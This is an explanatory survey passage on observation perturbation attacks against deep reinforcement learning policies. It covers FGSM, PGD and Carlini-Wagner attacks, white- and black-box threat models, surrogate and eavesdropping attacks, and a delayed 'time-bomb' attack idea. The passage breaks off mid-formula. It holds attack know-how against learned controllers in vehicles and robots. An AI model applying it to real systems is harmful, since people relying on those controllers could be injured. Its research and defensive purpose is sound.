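# Observation Perturbation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

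## What an observation attack is and what the attacker needs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network. After training, this network is a fixed function, called the policy, that maps the agent's observations to an action or a probability for each action. An observation perturbation attack changes the policy's input without changing the policy itself. The attacker alters the camera image or sensor readings, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, which causes the policy to choose an action unsuited to the actual situation.

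Researchers already knew that image classifiers fail in this way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that an imperceptible change to a picture can make a network confidently mislabel it, even if the network labelled the original correctly. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the idea to trained agents and said they were the first to do so.

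### The loop from state to reward

For example, in the Atari 2600 version of Pong, a table-tennis video game, the agent moves the right paddle and a built-in computer player moves the left. The state is the content of the console's memory at a given moment, including the ball's position and direction. The observation is the screen, which measures 210 by 160 colour pixels according to *Pong*, Farama's reference page for the current software version. The agent picks one of six actions, the console updates its state, and the agent receives a new screen and a reward of +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, or 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole game and ranges from −21 to +21.

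A single screen of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave their network the last four screens, each converted to greyscale, shrunk and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels. Later work largely kept this format. The input to a Pong policy is then 28,224 numbers, each of which an attacker can try to change.

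The other running example is Farama's *Walker2D*, in which a simulated two-legged robot made of seven body parts has to walk forward without falling. Its observation is only 17 numbers, the positions and speeds of its parts, and its action is six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each hinge. Almost any change to the input shifts these torques a little, which matters if the shifts add up to a fall, whereas a changed input in Pong has no effect unless it changes which action scores highest.

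### The agents under attack and their test beds

Most of the policies attacked in this literature were trained with one of two families of methods. The first family includes the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013. For each available action, the network estimates a Q-value, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the policy is deterministic. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the slightly discounted highest Q-value in the next state.

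Actor-critic methods train an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability to each action, and the critic estimates the expected return from the current state. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran many such learners in parallel on copies of the environment and named the method A3C. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round of updates and so avoids the destructively large policy changes of earlier methods. For robots, their actor outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque instead of a list of probabilities. A trained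 agent needs only its actor to run, so an attacker who copies a deployed controller may not get the critic, which several attacks depend on.

Atari and MuJoCo became the usual test beds. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gives programs a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, with images as observations and a short list of actions. MuJoCo simulates the physics of jointed bodies and their contact with the ground, and the walker is one of its standard tasks.

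### The attack as an equation

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write the attacked loop in a form that covers nearly all the work since 2017. With the common shorthand that $s_t$ stands both for the true state at step $t$ and for the clean observation of it, the loop is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

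Here $\pi$ is the victim's policy, $\delta_t$ the perturbation, $P$ the environment's transition rule, and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The victim chooses its action from $s_t + \delta_t$, but the environment moves on from the true state, $s_t$. In Pong, for example, perturbing the observation doesn't move the ball. A perturbation can therefore do harm only by changing the victim's action. The harm can last beyond that step, because once the walker has stumbled, it is still stumbling at the next step even if the policy then receives an unperturbed observation.

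The attacker usually wants the lowest possible return over the whole episode, which is harder to achieve than a wrong action at one step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) later developed a theory for this goal, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

Training-time attacks differ from observation attacks because they tamper with data or rewards while the policy is still learning, which corrupts the final weights. An opponent who acts in the environment, such as the other player in a two-player game, changes the true state, which the victim still observes accurately.

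### Measuring the size of a change

The attacker's budget limits the size of the change, which is commonly measured in one of three ways. Here, $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of the $d$ input numbers.

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i| .$$

An infinity-norm bound limits the change to each pixel but lets the attacker change all of them. A 2-norm bound limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed observations. A 1-norm bound limits the sum of the absolute changes, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few.

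To compare the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms fairly, Huang and colleagues set their budgets to $\epsilon$, $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon d$, which are the sizes under each norm of a change of $\epsilon$ to all $d$ input values. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, an attacker in Pong can change every value by up to 0.001, move the whole input a Euclidean distance of up to 0.168, or change the values by a total of about 28. The last budget is enough to draw a second ball by turning 28 black pixels white.

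Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear unit to explain why a change of a thousandth per pixel can matter. The unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes very little. Deep networks are not linear, but many behave nearly so over short distances. On this account, small changes add up to far less in the walker, which has 17 inputs, than in Pong, and experiments on robots do tend to use larger budgets.

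Budgets from different tasks can't be compared directly, though. A joint angle and a joint speed have different units, so the same $\epsilon$ allows a larger relative change in one than in the other. Some agents also rescale their inputs before the network receives them. Fan and colleagues apply the budget to the raw readings, before any rescaling, and their values range from 0.05 to 0.20 on three simulated robot tasks but from 0.003 to 0.007 on a driving task. These ranges alone don't show which victim is more fragile.

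### Three ways to compute a perturbation

All three standard methods come from image classification and use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which measures how a small change in each pixel would change the output.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta, s, a^*)\big).$$

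The step moves every input number by the full budget in whichever direction makes the action $a^*$ less likely. Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $J$ is a loss that rises as the probability of $a^*$ falls. For a classifier, $a^*$ would be the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the action the victim rates highest, assuming that a well-trained agent is usually right. DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a small change in the input usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient of this rule is zero almost everywhere. They therefore converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities, but only for the attacker's calculation. Under a 2-norm budget the step becomes $\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\nabla_s J / \lVert \nabla_s J \rVert_2$. Under a 1-norm budget the attacker pushes the pixels with the largest gradients to their limits, one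 at a time, until the budget runs out.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats a smaller step of size $\alpha$:

$$s^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(s^{k} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J(\theta, s^{k}, a^*))\big).$$

After each step the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the result back inside the budget, so the attacker can follow a gradient that changes direction. FGSM is the one-step case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns the loss on one image and does not carry over to the return of an episode, where the perturbation that maximises the loss at one step may not cause the most damaging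 action.

**The Carlini-Wagner attack** turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\, f(s+\delta), \qquad f(s') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(s') - Z_t(s'),\; 0\Big),$$

where $p$ selects the norm, $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for action $i$ (for a DQN, the Q-value) and $t$ is the action the attacker wants. The penalty $f$ is positive for as long as some other action outscores $t$, so the search trades the size of the change against the failure to make $t$ win, at a rate set by $c$. In their 2-norm version they square the norm, and a change of variables keeps every pixel between black and white. The result is a distance, the least change found that flips the decision, rather than a yes or no at a given budget.

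That precision takes a lot of computation. In comparing variants of the attack, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame of a 60-hertz game makes 15 decisions a second, which leaves about 67 milliseconds for each. An emulator can pause while the attacker computes the perturbation, but a moving robot can't, so FGSM and short runs of PGD are more natural choices for a live attack. Fan and colleagues use 25 steps.

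The walker has no list of actions to rank, so there is no obvious $a^*$ or $t$. Choosing what $J$ should measure is therefore a research question in itself.

### What the attacker knows

The formulas assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the victim, which requires the victim's weights. The literature calls this case white-box and the case without weights black-box. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds grey-box for partial knowledge. These labels are coarse, because two black-box attackers can have very different kinds of access. Fan and colleagues sort attacks by the specific access each one requires, and the table adapts their scheme.

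| What the attacker has | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the victim | Random noise within the budget, the baseline a serious attack has to beat |
| The victim's weights | Exact gradients for FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner |
| The victim's critic | An estimate of how much return a given mistake costs |
| A simulator of the task | Training a substitute policy and using its gradients in place of the victim's |
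| Queries (the victim's answers to chosen inputs) | Fitting a copy of the victim, or testing perturbations directly |
| Recordings of normal operation | Learning how the victim's task unfolds without contacting the victim |

Attackers can combine several kinds of access. Fan and colleagues' method uses 20 recorded episodes per victim and a simulator that matches the task, and needs neither the victim's weights nor queries to it. But their attacker must also read the current observation at every step and replace it with a false one before the controller acts. On a real system, that access to the live input may be harder to get than a copy of the network, while experiments in simulation assume the attacker already has it.

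### Where the change enters

An attacker can alter an observation at any stage on its way to the policy. The earliest stage is the scene itself. Huang and colleagues suggested painting a road surface to confuse a car's lane-following policy, and later researchers built physical attacks of this kind. Such an attacker needs no access to the machine but cannot control single pixels, because light and viewing angle affect what the camera records. At the sensor, an attacker can supply a false position signal. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a car that drives into a wall because its GPS reading is wrong. On the data link between sensor and computer, an attacker can rewrite each reading exactly, though only in the format that the link carries.

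The last place is the computer's memory, after preprocessing. Most of the early Atari attacks belong here, even where this isn't stated in their descriptions. A Pong policy receives four screens at a time, and each screen stays in its input for four decisions in a row. If an attacker alters the image as it leaves the console, that alteration stays in the input for the next three decisions. An attacker who can write to memory can instead recompute all four screens at every step, including those the policy has already seen. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, between attacks on the agent's internal state and more realistic attacks that change what the environment delivers.

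An attacker with a very small perturbation budget also needs access to the computer's memory. A digital image normally stores each pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels about 0.004 apart. Rounding to the nearest level removes a change of 0.001, and Huang and colleagues note that their perturbed inputs at that budget are identical to the originals in 8-bit form. An ordinary camera or video file therefore cannot carry such a perturbation, which exists only in the decimal numbers that the computer passes to the network.

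## 2017: small gradient perturbations defeat Atari players

At the start of 2017, nobody knew whether trained policies shared image classifiers' vulnerability to small perturbations, and there were reasons to doubt it. An agent gathers its own training data by playing, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the training algorithm, and even the random starting weights, affect which states the agent meets. Two policies that play Pong equally well could therefore rely on different features of the screen, and some algorithms might produce policies that resist attack. An agent is also trained to collect return over a whole episode, while a classifier is trained to get each picture right, and the agent can often make up for one bad action with the next few.

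Two groups independently tested gradient attacks on Atari agents and submitted their papers to the same workshop. Huang and colleagues varied the game, the training algorithm and the norm used to limit the perturbation. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used only Pong and one algorithm, and compared the gradient attack with random noise. In both studies, the agents failed under changes that a person could not see.

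### An attack on the victim's favourite action

Both groups used FGSM with the victim's own preferred action as the label. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \pi(a^*\mid s+\delta),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s),$$

and FGSM gives an approximate answer in one step. Later papers, among them Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call this attack MinBest, because it minimises the probability of the action the victim rates best. Researchers on image classifiers had already used a network's own answer in place of a missing true label.

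To get a usable gradient from DQN, Huang and colleagues replaced its hard choice of action with a softmax of the Q-values, $p_a = e^{Q_a}/\sum_b e^{Q_b}$. The loss $J=-\log p_{a^*}$ then has the gradient

$$\nabla_s J=\sum_a p_a\,\big(\nabla_s Q_a-\nabla_s Q_{a^*}\big).$$

Each term raises another action's Q-value relative to that of $a^*$, and the actions with Q-values closest to that of $a^*$ get the most weight. If the victim's Q-value for $a^*$ is far above the rest, the other actions' probabilities are tiny and so is the gradient, but FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it still takes a full-size step.

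MinBest has two weaknesses. First, the attacker cannot choose which action replaces the preferred one. Kos and Song checked the six actions in Pong by hand and found only three effects: up, down and no movement, so switching the victim from one "up" action to the other does no harm.

Second, the attack uses the victim's preferred action as its label, so when that action is a mistake, steering the agent away from it may raise the return. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, found a few cases in which the return rose under a stronger version of this attack, for example from 33.2 to 33.4 in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The agent in that case had received robust training, and the rise is about as large as the measurement error, so the effect is possible in principle, but these numbers hardly establish it.

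### Four games, three algorithms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. They chose the last two partly because they involve several enemies at once. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. All three algorithms used the same small network, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 256 units, so the architecture cannot explain differences between the algorithms.

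For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80 per cent of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy qualified. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes, with the attack applied throughout. Ten episodes is a small sample for games with variable scores, but the drops in return were large.

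Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.001, the return fell by half or more in many cases. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also worked, though less well. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to infinity-norm attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

At equal $\epsilon$ the 1-norm attack did the most damage. This follows largely from the way Huang and colleagues matched the budgets. If the score that decides between two actions is linear in the input, with weights $w$ on $n$ pixels, and if no pixel reaches its limit, the three attacks can shift the score by at most

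$$\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\ \le\ \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\lVert w\rVert_2\ \le\ \epsilon n\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty$$

for the infinity-norm, 2-norm and 1-norm budgets respectively. The three are equal only if every pixel has the same weight. When a few pixels matter much more than the rest, as the ball does in Pong, an attacker who can spend everything on those pixels gains a great deal. The price is that the change becomes visible.

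In one published example, a DQN agent is about to return the ball and chooses a good action on the original input. The 1-norm attack adds a false ball below the real one, and the agent chooses a different action, misses the real ball and loses the point. The method ranks pixels by their gradients and has no built-in concept of a ball. The pixels with the largest gradients turned out to be those where a ball would change the agent's decision.

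The false ball is weaker evidence of a defect in the network than the invisible perturbation. A person who saw two balls on the screen might also move to the wrong one, and a policy that ignored ball-shaped patches would play badly. The invisible infinity-norm perturbation, however, causes the same miss with a change that contains no information a player could use.

### Why aligned changes beat random noise

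Comparing the attack with noise of the same size tests whether any disturbance would disrupt these policies. A short calculation shows what to expect.

The usual Atari input has 28,224 values. Suppose again that a linear score decides between two actions, and that all its weights have the same magnitude $m$, some positive and some negative. A change of $\epsilon$ per value, aligned with the signs of the weights, moves the score by $28{,}224\,\epsilon m$. Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change instead. Most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{28{,}224}\,\epsilon m = 168\,\epsilon m$. The ratio is

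$$\frac{n\,\epsilon m}{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon m}=\sqrt{n}=168.$$

The aligned change is 168 standard deviations from the mean, so chance will never produce it. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=1$, the attacker moves the score by 28.2, while noise typically moves it by 0.17. For noise to typically move the score by 28.2, each pixel would have to change by 0.168, or about 43 of the 255 brightness steps, which would cover the screen in obvious static.

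The factor of 168 is an upper limit. With unequal weights, the factor is $\lVert w\rVert_1/\lVert w\rVert_2$, which is smaller. If only a tenth of the pixels affected the score, all equally, it would be 53.

Kos and Song tried this on a trained A3C agent. The agent's input was a single 42 by 42 pixel greyscale image, for which the linear factor is 42. They drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\beta$. Noise with $\beta$ up to 0.02 barely changed the agent's score, while noise with $\beta$ of 0.05 or more ruined it. FGSM succeeded with a budget of 0.001. The noise therefore had to be more than twenty times as large as the FGSM perturbation to do comparable harm, the order of magnitude the linear account predicts.

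The agreement does not support a stronger conclusion. An even smaller FGSM budget might have worked, which would make the gap wider. The noise only brightened the image, by $\beta/2$ on average, so part of its effect may come from a change in overall brightness that coin-toss noise would not cause. Kos and Song describe the gap as one order of magnitude in one place and several in another.

Kos and Song also plotted the agent's most frequent action as the image moved along two directions, one given by FGSM and the other random. For a linear policy, such a plot would show a few regions with straight borders. Theirs was fragmented, even after they merged actions with identical effects. The linear account therefore roughly predicts the size of the effect but describes the policy's decision borders poorly. Some of the fragments may be due to chance, since they sampled a randomised policy only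 seven times at each point, and the most frequent action could easily vary where actions were nearly tied.

Sun and colleagues later compared MinBest with random noise over 1,000 episodes per result. Their agents used A2C, a close relative of A3C. The table shows a selection of their results, with each perturbation budget also given in steps of an 8-bit image.

| Victim and game | Budget | Budget in 8-bit steps | Return without attack | With random noise | With MinBest |
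|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 21 | 21 | −10 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 20 | 20 | −4 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 0.51 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1.28 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 |

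Noise lowered the DQN agent's score by about a quarter in Seaquest and had little or no effect in the other games. MinBest made an agent that had played Pong perfectly lose by a clear margin, with a fifth of the perturbation budget that Huang and colleagues had used. The damage therefore comes mainly from the direction of the perturbation rather than from the agent's general fragility.

### The change that vanishes on rounding

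Rounding to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a brightness step (half of 1/255, or about 0.002). Huang and colleagues' budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, and most of Sun and colleagues' budgets are even smaller (see the third column of the table). Such perturbations work only for an attacker who can access the computer's memory, and that attacker could probably overwrite the agent's chosen action directly.

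Researchers on image classifiers knew that rounding pixel values could spoil an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded every attacked image before counting a success, and when rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time. They observed that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1 but cannot be ignored when the changes are very small. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) analysed 35 attack methods and judged 29 of them to be affected. They also tested 20 published tools. For eight of these, the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points after rounding, and in the worst cases it could drop from 100 to 10 per cent.

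FGSM was the only affected tool for which they could avoid the loss entirely by changing its settings. It moves every pixel by the same amount, so an attacker only has to choose a budget that is a whole number of steps. The rounding objection therefore applies to the budget of 0.001, not to FGSM itself. The early result measured how sensitive the networks are. Whether an attacker could exploit that sensitivity through an ordinary image depends on what happens at a full step or more.

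### Results that survive rounding

The false ball in Huang and colleagues' 1-norm attack would still appear in an 8-bit image, because the attack turns pixels fully black or white. Kos and Song also ran FGSM at 0.005, just over one 8-bit step. Sun and colleagues' attack on a Seaquest agent trained with A2C also had a budget just over one step, and it cut the agent's return by 80 per cent.

Later work on defences used the full step as its unit. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) set the budget at 0.004 for this reason, and others followed with 1/255 and its multiples. For comparison, these papers also report how undefended agents perform under attack. The DQN rows below come from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the A3C rows come from Oikarinen and colleagues. Both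 groups used ten iterations of PGD to push the agent away from the action it would otherwise take.

| Undefended victim and game | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
| DQN, Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DQN, BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3C, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
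| A3C, BankHeist | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| A3C, RoadRunner | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |

The objection makes no difference for DQN. A change of one brightness step per pixel, which nobody would notice on a screen, reduces all four agents to the lowest possible score or close to it. MinBest had the same effect in Li and colleagues' tests, where the agents' return was −21 in Pong and zero in the other three games at every budget.

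The papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Oikarinen et al. and Li et al. both took their standard DQN from a set of trained networks that Zhang et al. released in 2020. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) provides a separate measurement, using a different version of the game environment. There, MinBest at 3/255 cut the return from 34.0 to 5.5 in Freeway and from 45,527 to 2,985 in RoadRunner, and PGD cut both to zero. The collapse is nearly as complete as with Zhang et al.'s networks, so it doesn't depend on that one set.

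The early experiments also let the attacker rewrite screens already stored in the agent's memory, and whole-step budgets do not address that objection. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, considered this access unrealistic and restricted FGSM to the newest screen. They also gave it the harder task of making a DQN agent take a particular action at each step. In Space Invaders it succeeded in up to about 75 per cent of steps. Their budgets were much larger, however, at a few hundredths of the brightness range, and a budget of 0.03 is nearly eight brightness steps. The experiment shows that an attacker can redirect most actions without changing the stored screens, but not that one brightness step would be enough.

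### Whether DQN is the weak one

The A3C rows of the table fit less well with the early findings. Huang and colleagues had found A3C agents more resistant than DQN agents but still clearly vulnerable at 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agent won every point in Pong at 3/255, nearly twelve times that budget, without robust training. They suggest that their network's max-pooling layers helped, since these pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so absorb many small changes. They also suggest that the greater randomness in A3C training may have taught the agent to recover from an occasional wrong action.

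The first cause was absent from Huang and colleagues' experiment, where all algorithms shared one architecture. Sun and colleagues gave the A2C agent the larger budget in all five games where they attacked both kinds of agent, which also suggests some real difference between the algorithms. But the spread among actor-critic agents is larger than this gap. Sun and colleagues' A2C agent lost at Pong with a budget of 0.0005, while Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agent withstood a budget more than twenty times as large. The attacks differed in detail, but ten-step PGD is normally the stronger. Architecture and training details seem to matter at least as much as the choice between DQN and an actor-critic method.

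A high score under PGD doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Oikarinen and colleagues also computed a pessimistic score by working out which actions a perturbation could conceivably cause at each step and having the agent take the worst one. For the same A3C agent in Pong at 1/255, this score was −21, a total loss. Such calculations overestimate what an attacker can do, particularly for networks without robust training, so the true worst case at that budget lies between a perfect win and a total loss.

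## From 2017: attacks without access to the victim's network

An attacker who cannot read the victim's weights can train a separate network, called a surrogate, compute a perturbation on it and apply that perturbation to the victim's observations. The attack works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim. By 2017, researchers had often seen transfer between image classifiers, even ones with different architectures trained on different parts of a dataset. Those parts still contain similar images, whereas a Pong agent that waits near the top of the screen trains on different frames from one that waits near the bottom. Huang and colleagues therefore thought that black-box attacks on policies might fail.

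### Transfer between separately trained agents

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, measured how often perturbations transfer from one DQN to another on a custom version of Pong with three actions. They copied the first network at regular intervals during training and each time drew 100 observations from its stored experience. For each observation they computed a perturbation meant to cause a randomly chosen wrong action, once with FGSM and once with a method that changes only the most influential pixels. With either method, more than 70 per cent of the perturbations also affected a second network of similar architecture.

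However, the second network had learned from the same stored experience as the first, so the test did not show whether attacks transfer between networks trained on different experience, which was the doubtful case. It also counted single decisions rather than lost points. Behzadan and Munir mainly wanted to use transfer in a training-time attack, in which a replica of the victim supplies perturbations while the victim is still learning.

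Huang and colleagues let every agent gather its own data and tested two kinds of attacker. The first knows the victim's training algorithm, settings and architecture, and trains a surrogate from a different random start. The second does not know the algorithm and uses a surrogate trained with a different one. The tests covered every pairing of their well-performing policies. Attacks using the victim's own weights did the most damage, followed by those using surrogates trained with the same algorithm, then those using surrogates trained with another. Even the weakest of these attacks cut the return considerably in most games, especially at larger budgets. All the policies shared one architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong.

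Attacks with a 1-norm budget were an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with the victim's own weights. This may be because they can change something every agent relies on, such as the ball in Pong. Any competent Pong agent has to react to the ball, so a false one should mislead most agents, however they were trained. The effect of a faint change spread over the whole screen probably depends more on the peculiarities of one network.

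The linear account from the Atari experiments helps to explain why even a poor surrogate can work. Suppose that the victim's score has weights of equal size $m$ on $n$ inputs, and that the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign on a share $p$ of them. An FGSM perturbation computed on the surrogate then moves the victim's score by

$$\epsilon m n\,(2p-1),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{n}\,(2p-1)$$

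times the typical effect of random signs. With 28,224 inputs and $p=0.55$, the attack keeps only a tenth of its white-box effect but is still about 17 times as strong as noise. With the walker's 17 inputs and the same $p$, it is weaker than noise. Transfer should therefore come more easily on images than on a few sensor readings.

Later work found strong transfer between robot policies too. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked policies that had learned manipulation tasks by imitating demonstrations. The largest drops in task success under black-box transfer were 88, 99 and 100 per cent, on three different tasks. Because these policies learn from fixed recordings, they are closer to classifiers than are agents that gather their own data.

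### Surrogates trained on intercepted signals

Huang and colleagues' attacker needs a copy of the game. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took this away and let the attacker only eavesdrop on the victim. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera images to a server over a wireless link and receives its actions on a separate, perhaps encrypted, channel. The attacker can read and alter the images but may not see the actions or the rewards. They trained a different substitute network, which they call a proxy, for each case:

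- If the attacker sees only observations, the proxy predicts the next screen. The victim's paddle moves according to its action, so a network that predicts the movement has to learn something about the policy.
- If the attacker also sees rewards, the proxy predicts the victim's future return from the current screen.
- If the attacker also sees actions, the proxy imitates the victim by predicting which action it will take.

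FGSM needs a label, and the attacker uses the proxy's own output, as with a policy. For a proxy that predicts numbers, this makes the loss zero and gives no gradient, so Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant to the label. They argue that the attack works as long as the gradient of the proxy's loss has a similar shape to the victim's, even if the two models don't make the same decisions. This can happen when their tasks depend on the same parts of the screen.

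The victims were DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Ordinary agents did badly under small random noise, which would have made any attack look effective, so Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only agents trained with noise. They compared each proxy with a surrogate trained in the game itself. The imitator did about as much damage as the surrogate in all four games. The return predictor generally needed a larger budget. The next-screen predictor was weaker still, except in Breakout, where it roughly matched the others. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout's predictable screens. In Pong, the opponent's paddle also moves, and its movement gives no information about the victim's policy.

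They also found that an iterated attack with momentum did no better than a single FGSM step, although more steps normally help a white-box attacker. They attribute this to the extra steps fitting the perturbation too closely to the proxy. Each result averages only ten episodes, but the ranking of the proxies makes sense, since perturbations transferred better when the proxy had learned the victim's policy more directly.

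### Predicting a sequence of actions

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, also started from recordings of observations and actions, without access to the game or knowledge of the training method. They trained a network on 500 recorded episodes to predict the victim's next action, or its next ten, from its recent observations and actions and the current observation. For DQN victims, the network predicted the next action correctly 97 per cent of the time in Pong, 86 per cent in Space Invaders and 93 per cent in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart). For ten actions, the figures were 97, 82 and 83 per cent. They then ran FGSM or PGD on this network and, unlike in most Atari attacks, changed only the newest screen.

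Accurate prediction did not make the attacks effective. In Cartpole, the perturbations changed the victim's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same size did. But in all three games, they lowered the return barely more than noise did. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier research was seriously flawed because it did not use noise as a baseline.

That charge is too broad, since Kos and Song had compared FGSM with noise in 2017, and Sun and colleagues later found a large gap between them. Differences in perturbation budget explain much of the disagreement. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a 2-norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail under every method, including noise. Spread evenly over one 84 by 84 screen, this is about 0.0095 per pixel, or between two and three brightness steps. It is nearly fifty times the budget at which Sun and colleagues' DQN kept a perfect score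 in Pong under noise. If noise alone makes the agent fail, a better attack can do little more damage. Another problem is that Cartpole has only four inputs, so in the linear account even exact gradients would be only twice as effective as random signs.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks grew weaker as an episode went on. The recordings show only normal play, so the imitating network has no examples of how the victim recovers from mistakes. Its predictions become less reliable once the attack pushes the victim into situations the recordings don't cover, a weakness shared by all attacks based on imitation.

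Zhao and colleagues also used the ten-action predictions for what they call a time-bomb attack, in which the attacker perturbs a single observation so that the victim takes a different action several steps later. A truck might crash, for example, after the attacker has got away. Perturbations computed on a model of a DQN agent also worked to varying degrees on agents trained with A2C and with Rainbow, an extension of DQN. But the budget was 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps, and success rates consistently above 70 per cent required a budget of more than 0.7. The attack works by sending the agent down a different path, on which later actions are likely to differ anyway. Changing a later action is also much easier than forcing a particular one, and Zhao and colleagues note that the new path often does little harm to the score.

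### Querying the victim

An attacker who can submit inputs to the victim and read its outputs doesn't need a surrogate at all. The simplest method estimates the gradient one input at a time:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{J(s+h e_i)-J(s-h e_i)}{2h},$$

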